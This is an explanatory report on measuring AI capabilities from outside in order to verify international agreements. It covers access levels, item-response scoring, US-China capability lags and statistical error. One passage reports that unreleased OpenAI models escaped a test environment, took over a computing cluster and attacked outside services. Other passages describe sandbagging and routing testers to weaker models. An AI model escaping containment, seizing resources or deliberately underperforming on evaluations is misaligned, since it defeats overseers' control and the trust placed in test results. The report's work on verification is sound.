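# Measuring AI capabilities from outside to verify international agreements

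## What has to be measured, and from how far away

Remote measurement of AI capabilities means estimating what an AI system can do without having a copy of it. Companies, researchers and government institutes do this routinely, mostly by sending questions to a system over the internet and grading the replies. A state could use the same practice to check whether another state is keeping an agreement about its AI systems. This is harder because the other state may have good reasons to mislead the examiner, and the examiner may have access to nothing more than a login page or a satellite photograph.

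### Models, capability and elicitation

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Nobody can tell what a model will be able to do just by looking at its weights.

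Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model, copy it and retrain it. Many leading developers therefore keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends text to the developer's server, which runs the model on it and sends text back. Other developers release some "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

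A system's capability is what it can do when competent people prompt it and give it suitable tools, whether or not it usually does it. A model that gets a chemistry problem wrong in casual conversation may get it right if the user asks for step-by-step working, or allows twenty attempts and keeps the best one. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, computing budget and retraining to bring out a model's best performance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the software around a model can also change performance significantly while the underlying model stays the same. A capability score therefore always reflects both the model and the amount of elicitation, and a hurried tester will usually get a lower score from the same weights than a patient one.

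### What a tester would have to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as anything that gives one party to an agreement "greater confidence" in the other's compliance, usually by catching breaches. This standard is rightly modest, because the tester (the state or body that does the measuring) can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real violation (a false negative), or it can raise a false alarm about a violation that never happened (a false positive). With the same evidence, the tester can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If it raises the alarm at lower scores, it will miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent parties.

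Scores also carry chance error, which testers usually express as a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the same test, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and the tester drew those questions at random from a large pool. The usual approximation gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10,

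or roughly 50% to 70%. If the agreement forbids systems that score above 65%, this result settles nothing. The interval also covers only the luck of the draw. A model that held back, or a different model answering in its place, would produce an equally tidy interval around the wrong number.

What the tester has to establish depends on the agreement. The parties might agree that no system on either side may exceed a capability threshold, such as a given success rate at breaking into well-defended computer networks. To verify this, the tester has to account for every system the inspected party has, including any the tester has never heard of.

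The parties might instead require states to declare their systems and ask the tester to confirm that a declared system has the declared level of capability. This is a much narrower job, since it concerns one named system whose owner has admitted that it exists. The declaration could still be false, because a state may understate a system's capability to avoid attention or overstate it to impress a rival.

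The parties might instead care mainly that the gap between their capabilities has not grown. To check this, the tester needs four scores, one for each side at each of two dates, and their errors accumulate. If each score has an independent margin of ±5 points, the change in the gap has a margin of about ±10 points (the square root of 4 × 5²).

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts a cap with a weaker bargain that he calls reciprocal warning, in which both sides keep developing AI but warn each other of what is coming. In his worked example, they declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Daley thinks this bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last. It also requires less of a tester than a cap does, though someone still has to find undeclared runs.

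### The chain of inference

Suppose a tester questions the inspected party's systems, finds that every score falls below the threshold, and reports that the party is keeping to a cap. Written out, the argument behind the report goes roughly like this:

1. The tester knows of every system that the agreement covers.
2. The tester can reach those systems, in the sense of putting questions to them.
3. The systems that answer are the ones that the inspected party actually uses.
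4. The scores reflect what the systems are able to do.
5. The scores bear on the rule that the parties agreed.
6. Therefore the inspected party is complying.

The logic is fine. The trouble is that each of the five premises can be false while the other four are true.

Testing a developer's public products does not reveal every system that exists. Developers run models internally before they release them, and some of those models matter a good deal. The American think tank IFP reports that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A foreign tester with an account for OpenAI's public products could have tested only other models that month.

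Evaluators usually need someone's permission to access an AI system. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise in testing the most advanced models than any other part of the government. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that CAISI's arrangements with the leading developers are all voluntary, and that China still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator. If a government needs its own companies' consent to test their models, a rival government can hardly expect easier access.

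An outside tester also has to establish which model is answering. A customer sees the text that the server returns but not the weights that produced it. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change considerably in the weeks between an outside evaluation and its release, which can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer may also deliberately route the tester's questions to a weaker model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists, as an example of a claim worth proving, that the model running on a particular set of chips is the one that passed certain tests. The problem is real, though Amodo has an interest in it because it builds verification hardware.

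Even when the tester is querying the right model, the score may understate its ability. Commercial products filter dangerous requests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these filters can hide the model's full ability, while limits on the number of queries may leave the tester with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result. The developer, or the model itself, may also deliberately lower the score, which researchers call sandbagging.

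Finally, the test has to fit the rule. A June 2026 US executive order sets up a classified benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". According to Asia Society, it mainly concerns cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in biology. Rival states would also have to agree on the test, which is awkward if one of them keeps its thresholds secret to avoid revealing what its own cyber forces can do.

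Doubts about the premises compound. For illustration, if a tester were 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Scher and Thiergart say the main difficulties of evaluating another country's models are getting the correct model, making the evaluation effective, and keeping the process secure for both parties. Security is not among the five premises because it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, but it greatly affects whether anyone will let the tester in.

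### Success and failure as evidence

If a model breaks into a test network, it is able to do so, and no number of later failures will change that. If it fails, the tester has learned only that this prompt, with these tools and this many attempts, was not enough. Somebody else's prompt might do better. Charnock and colleagues put the practical point in terms of coverage: sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so the result depends on which elicitation techniques the evaluator happens to use. (There is also a mathematical proof, which makes the limit a strict one.)

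A success can also mislead, because the model may have seen the test answers during training or a human expert may be typing behind the interface. Testers can reduce these risks, for example by writing fresh questions and asking for many answers quickly. The only remedy for a misleading failure is more effort to draw out the capability, and the tester never knows when that effort has been enough.

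The asymmetry makes some agreements much easier to check than others. A tester who can only question a system can show that a party has broken a capability cap, but not that it has kept one. The tester can confirm that a declared system is at least as capable as its owner says, but has much more trouble confirming that it is no more capable. Gaps between parties are even harder to check. Each side's score is only a lower bound on its true ability, so the difference between the scores puts no limit on the difference in ability, which could be larger or smaller.

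### Degrees of distance

How much a tester can do about any of this depends on how close it gets. Charnock and colleagues drew up three access levels for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. The levels combine access to the model, information about it, and time. They fit in the middle of a longer scale:

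| Tester's position | What the tester has | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in hand | The file itself | Run, retrain and inspect the model without asking anyone |
| AL3 | View of the model's internal states, full internal test reports, more than 20 working days | Probe for hidden abilities from inside; retrain with its own training objective |
| AL2 | Retraining on its own data, probabilities behind each output, details of the developer's test methods | Estimate abilities more accurately from fewer questions |
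| AL1 | Questions and answers, versions without safety training, switchable filters, the model's written reasoning, at least 20 working days | Separate refusals from inability; find the obvious dangers |
| Customer account | The public product, with its filters and query limits | Show that some abilities are present |
| Outside the fence | Sight of buildings and power supply | Estimate how much computing the site could support |

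A developer can offer AL3 access through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers, in which case it still controls the machine on which the test runs. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "black-box" access, a term that strictly means only sending inputs and seeing outputs. But an AL1 tester also gets a version of the model without safety training or filters, which paying customers don't have.

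As of early 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access, the kind of model access that defines AL3, on a closed model. Two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These arrangements were friendly, as is one of the closest that any government has disclosed. According to Asia Society, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear proliferation risk in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. A rival state would struggle to get even AL1 access, partly because testers can steal more as their access gets closer.

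From farthest away, the tester asks the model no questions and measures computing power instead. Data centres and their power sources are visible from outside, as Daley observes, and engineers know how to measure computing power. It also bears on capability. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. But computing power is only an ingredient of capability, and the Board notes that even a tamper-detecting power meter on the chips could not reveal what they were computing. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than hunt for secret data centres, because a search for buildings may miss some and many modest sites can pool their work on one model.

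### The seismograph precedent

States have bargained over measurement at a distance before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions from far away, but seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake. A treaty that relied on seismographs alone would have risked missed violations and false alarms. Inspectors on the ground could settle the doubtful cases, but they could also observe other things while they were there. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

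Neither figure came from a seismologist. Daley reads each as a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. The sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap of four inspections a year was not the only obstacle to a complete test ban. The talks failed to produce one, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checking.

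An AI agreement could be narrowed in the same way, to cover only what the available instruments can detect. Daley limits the comparison to method. Some arms-control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, and a race that might end in a lasting monopoly offers no such basis. AI is also harder to verify for a technical reason. The Soviet Union had little control over how the ground carried a shock wave to a foreign seismograph, whereas an AI developer runs the interface that supplies all of the tester's evidence.

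### The political setting in 2026

The US and China have announced a government dialogue on AI, but so far no limit on capability that a tester could check. Beijing announced the dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Washington had issued no statement by July, Asia Society noted, but in September the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called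 for coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, though neither side has explained how that will work. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter now has more than 1,300 signatories. IFP has proposed using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

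## Scoring a model from its answers

Governments already publish measurements of a rival country's AI systems. In December 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, published a table of eight test scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 93% on a set of competition maths problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92%, and 56% on a set of software repairs, where GPT-5 scored 63%. Readers can't easily tell from such figures how far behind the model was overall, and each new test makes this harder. By May 2026 CAISI had begun to reduce such tables to one number per model and to convert the gap between two countries' models into months.

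### Ability and difficulty

The method comes from school exams. Item response theory (IRT) estimates, from one pile of answer sheets, both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and individual test tasks as the questions. Its fullest account of the procedure is in the appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

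σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicted results well.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which does not depend on the task's difficulty. The method can therefore compare models that took different tests.

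Suppose model A answers 73 of 100 questions on an old test, and that the questions are all equally hard. Call their difficulty 0. A's odds are 73/27, or about e¹, so its ability is 1. On a newer test A answers only 27 of 100, which puts the difficulty of the newer questions at 2. Model B never took the old test, but it answers 50 of 100 on the new one, so its ability is also 2. B is therefore one unit better than A, and the formula predicts that it would get 88% on the test it never took. (Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of these predictions. Only differences on the scale mean anything.)

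With real data, the task difficulties are unknown at the start, so a computer has to estimate them together with the models' abilities. The standard method, maximum likelihood, begins with a guess at all the abilities and difficulties. The computer calculates the probability of each observed success and failure under that guess, multiplies these probabilities together, and adjusts the guess until the product is as large as possible. The one-parameter version ranks models that attempted the same tasks only by how many they solved, so a model gets no extra credit for solving hard tasks while failing easy ones.

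Without adjustment, this procedure would give the most weight to whichever benchmark has the most tasks. CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, has 489 tasks, while the maths contest OTIS-AIME has 30. For its May evaluation, CAISI weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. A benchmark that is alone in its domain therefore counts for a fifth of the total, and one of three counts for a fifteenth. There is no statistical reason for hacking to count exactly as much as mathematics, so two governments would have to negotiate the weights.

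Finally, CAISI rescales the abilities into points, much like chess Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a lead of 200 points roughly triples them. One unit of θ is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points.

### Nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) applied this method to V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in preview that spring. To draw the trend over time it fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. For the comparison of V4 with current American models it used nine benchmarks:

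| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
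| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Ability in points** | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** |

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4. On a task that V4 solves half the time, that difference raises the odds of success from even to about 3 to 1, so Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 and would solve the same task about 93% of the time.

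The margins are 95% confidence intervals, small enough to separate these three models clearly. They don't separate V4 from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 ± 46. If the two errors are independent, V4 leads by 51 ± 54 points, so the American model could be slightly ahead.

A single number summarizes each model fairly only if the better model tends to be better at everything, but V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. Opus 4.6 scored 92% on OTIS-AIME. If the 199-point gap between the models held for every task, V4 should have scored between 79% and 92%, depending on how much the problems vary in difficulty. It scored 97%. On the hacking puzzles, the same reasoning predicts between 21% and 46%, and V4's 32% is within that range, although CAISI ran V4 on only some of the puzzles and used the fitted model to estimate the full score. V4's overall score of 800 therefore combines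 very good performance in contest mathematics with an ability to break into computers that is well behind Opus 4.6's. A treaty about cyberattacks would need a separate measure of that second ability.

The fitting may also be less reliable than the margins imply. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that exam statisticians usually have many students and few questions, while AI testers have few models and a great many tasks. They compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The older tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the ones that scaled could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. CAISI's 35 models are a small set by the standards of human testing. CAISI's simple formula requires estimating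 fewer quantities than the alternatives, which should help, but nobody has shown by how much.

### From points to months

A gap of 460 points means little to a diplomat, so CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and works out how long ago the other country's models were at the same level. In the July report, CAISI counts a model as part of its country's frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from that country. It then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support reasoning. The capability lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

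V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI found that American models had generally led by about that much. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, the uncertainty of ±28 points in V4's score amounts to about half a month either way.

The definition of the lag matters more than this. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. CAISI's eight months is a backward-looking gap. A government that wants to know how long its lead will last needs the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot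 announced in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months. The same analyst estimated that Chinese models would take 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14, to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Release dates also introduce some error, because developers can have a model in use internally before they release it. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but a version of it had been available to employees since 24 February. If one country's developers hold models back for longer than the other's, a lag calculated from release dates will be wrong by the difference.

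### The dispute over the eight months

DeepSeek's own benchmark results were much more favorable. CAISI wrote that they put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek itself claimed less. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it estimated from reasoning tests that V4 trailed the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months", and said that V4 approached Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in its internal tests of agent work. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates therefore differed by a few months, which is still large compared with the statistical error.

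CAISI defends its higher figure on two grounds. First, it committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. Second, two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, were not public, which made it hard for any developer to train on the answers. V4 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on both, while the two models were close on most of the public tests. A similar gap appeared in July with GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

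CAISI also checked that it was running V4 properly, by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This is good evidence as far as it goes. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, and much of V4's deficit came from tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools. A set-up that handicapped V4 only on the longer tasks would have passed the check. (CAISI gave all the models the same tools and token budgets, which makes the comparison fair without guaranteeing that it shows each model at its best.)

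Critics question whether an American agency's findings on this should be trusted. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, thought DeepSeek had probably tuned V4 to public benchmarks, but also offered the less charitable reading that "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion, since a tester can skew the result just by being slower to fix bugs that affect one side's models.

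The charge is partly mistaken. The comment listed CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI describes it as public, and the ARC-AGI-2 set belongs to a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. That leaves PortBench, which carries a tenth of the weight across the nine benchmarks. But the objection to PortBench is sound, because the secrecy that stops developers from studying the test also stops DeepSeek from checking whether it is any good. The Chinese government would put little trust in an American promise that the questions are fair.

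The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised a different objection, suggesting that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It contrasted CAISI's chart, where the gap between the two countries widens, with the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where the gap stays roughly constant. Part of the contrast could come from the scales. The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, and on a bounded scale a constant gap in points can correspond to a growing gap in ability. If scores of 50 and 40 become 90 and 80, the difference is still ten points, but the odds ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.25. scaling01 tried correcting for this and still found faster peak growth at Moonshot and Z.ai than at the American companies, so the scale doesn't fully explain the contrast. The two indexes also test different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up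 58% of the Artificial Analysis weighting.

The two sides disagree about which tests should count, and more runs of the same tests would not settle that. Neither has shown that the other's scores are false. CAISI has also changed its own choice of tests. Its overall scale covered five domains in May but only four by July, after it dropped abstract reasoning. The change may have been sensible, but two parties who wanted to know whether the gap between them had grown since May would have to score both dates with the same suite.

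### Epoch's alternative scale

The research organisation Epoch AI builds its scale in another way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the idea, which is to stitch together many separate benchmarks so that models can be compared even if no single test covers them all. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with a model's overall score on each benchmark, where CAISI works with individual tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

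σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability and D_b the benchmark's difficulty. The new term, α_b, is a slope that shows how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level of difficulty.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore measures capability much more precisely in that range. In Epoch's model, the information in a score grows with the square of the slope, so if the two benchmarks are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score provides nearly seven times as much information. A steep benchmark gives almost no information about models far above or below its difficulty, because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

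Epoch thus estimates from the data the weights that CAISI sets by hand. Officials no longer choose the weights, but Epoch still has to choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much this choice matters. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from one field at a time, such as mathematics or software engineering.

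Epoch fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for every quantity, and publishes a 90% interval for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. To fix the scale, it sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use dates or computing power, but the estimated capabilities still rise in roughly a straight line over time, which is mild evidence that the index tracks something real.

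Epoch AI's scale would be an awkward basis for a legal limit. Its *FAQ* explains that the scores of old models can shift slightly when new results come in, because Epoch refits everything together. A system could therefore cross a treaty threshold without being changed. CAISI's scale has the same problem. Freezing the task difficulties at the date of signature would fix both scales, but it would give developers time to train on the frozen tasks. Epoch also relies on some scores that developers report for their own models. It reduces the influence of these scores by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, but concedes that a developer who optimises for particular benchmarks can still get too high a score.

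Two respected scales gave very different estimates of how far Kimi K3 lagged behind American models. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot, its developer, chose. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month Chinese lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger scaling01 calculated a lag of about one and a half months from that index. On the ECI, a preliminary score of 155.5 put K3 between two American models that were four to five months old. Trend lines gave longer lags on both scales, at 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. These are one blogger's calculations from early data, but the largest of the four estimates is about four times the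 smallest, even though all were made for the same model in the same week.

### The lag in hacking skill

If an agreement concerns one dangerous skill, the parties can avoid some of this trouble by measuring only that skill. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this for cyberattacks. It estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, without an overall scale, by giving both the same tasks and looking for the older closed model that performs most like each open one.

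UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that take an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it at all four difficulty levels. V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. UK AISI also ran both on a "cyber range", a simulated company network that the model has to break into step by step. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier in cyber skills. UK AISI concluded that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers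 the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

CAISI had fitted a separate cyber scale for GLM-5.2 and also found it similar to Opus 4.6, one of the models that UK AISI matched it with on short tasks. The two institutes are close partners, so their results are not fully independent, but they used different tasks and methods. Their agreement is probably the best sign so far that a lag in a single skill can be measured to within a few months.

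UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which the model has to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A week earlier, K3 had come third on a general index.

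The range that UK AISI had used before consists of a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and the most capable American models reached step 28.5, but K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That one run would be enough to show that K3 breached an agreement forbidding any system able to complete the attack.

In December the institute reported a much stronger result for the next version. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new ranges with better defences, on which K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. The Chinese company Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so it was four or five months behind, depending on which date is used. The institute thinks the gap "has broadly held". In July it had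 warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump in hacking ability that the best closed models had made that spring.

"Comparably" is a loose word here. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on one of the ranges K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, and that neither model completed the hardest range. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so either model could succeed several times as often as the other. The number of steps completed in each attempt adds some information, but a tester would need many more runs to enforce a limit.

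### With the weights in hand

All these Chinese models are open-weight, which makes them the easiest kind of foreign system to measure. CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without sending any questions to DeepSeek's or Z.ai's services. Neither company could therefore swap in a weaker model during the test, limit the number of questions, or read the private questions in its server logs. CAISI could also repeat any test, and so could a sceptic in another country with enough hardware. The result applies to the published weights, and CAISI notes that tests of the companies' online services might have come out differently.

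The American half of the comparison depended on the developers' cooperation. CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud interfaces, and for the capability tests in its July report it used versions of the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. A Chinese institute checking CAISI's figure for GPT-5.5 would have had to use the public product, with its filters on, and might well have measured a smaller American lead even if it tested honestly.

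Even a short wait for a model's weights can limit an assessment. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, and could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way K3 was hosted. They placed K3 on their overall cyber scale using only the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and its margin of error is wider than that of any other model on the chart.

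## How far a score can be wrong without any cheating

The tester's score can be wrong even when the inspected party is honest and supplies the right model. Part of the error is sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of questions and shrinks as the tester adds more. The rest is systematic error, which comes from how the tester runs the test and pushes the score in the same direction every time. Adding questions does not reduce systematic error, and the confidence interval printed beside a score usually leaves it out.

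### How many tasks a threshold needs

A score's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of independent tasks. If a model solves 46% of 285 tasks, the standard error is about 3 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 40% to 52%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many tasks.

Suppose an agreement forbids systems that can solve more than 50% of some class of hacking tasks, and the tester wants an 80% chance that a violating system's whole 95% confidence interval will lie above 50%. If the system's true success rate is d above the limit, the test needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² tasks, or roughly 2/d², where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Catching a system that can solve 60% of the tasks therefore takes about 200 tasks, while catching one that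 can solve 55% takes about 800, and 52% about 5,000. The 70 short tasks in UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models, run once each, would reliably catch only a system at least about 17 percentage points over the limit.

Even a large test doesn't always show which of two models is better. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. For three of the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking, the scores were too close to show which model was better, though comparing the models question by question might have shown this for some of them.

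These calculations treat the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes a model's performance on the listed questions ("benchmark accuracy") from its performance on all questions like them ("generalized accuracy"). A treaty would nearly always be about generalized accuracy, which has the wider interval.

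Running the same tasks again helps less than it seems to. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A tester who runs 285 tasks five times has 1,425 results, and putting n = 1,425 into the formula gives a margin of only ±2.6 points. But five runs of one task are not five independent pieces of evidence about how the model would do on new tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a score from N tasks with R runs each as

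(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N,

where σ_b² measures how much the model's success rate varies from task to task and μ_w how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Repetition reduces only the second term. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each under two different prompts. On about 80% of the problems a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so the second term was small to begin with. Pooling the runs made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. At the rates they measured, the correct margin for 285 tasks run five times is about ±5.2 points, against ±5.8 for a single run.

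Their models ran at a low randomness setting, and the ratio can be quite different elsewhere. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests that British, EU and Australian institutes ran on two open-weight models, using hacking puzzles with ten attempts at each. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the puzzles, and the other did so for 49%. Repetition reduced the uncertainty more there, but the uncertainty still levelled off after about five attempts.

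Related tasks distort the calculation in a similar way. If ten tasks depend on the same software flaw, a model that knows the flaw may solve all ten, and the tester learns little more than one task would have shown. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard correction, clustered standard errors. According to Chandrahas, the corrected errors can be more than three times the uncorrected ones. Tripling the error would turn ±6 points into ±17, the margin for a test with only 32 tasks.

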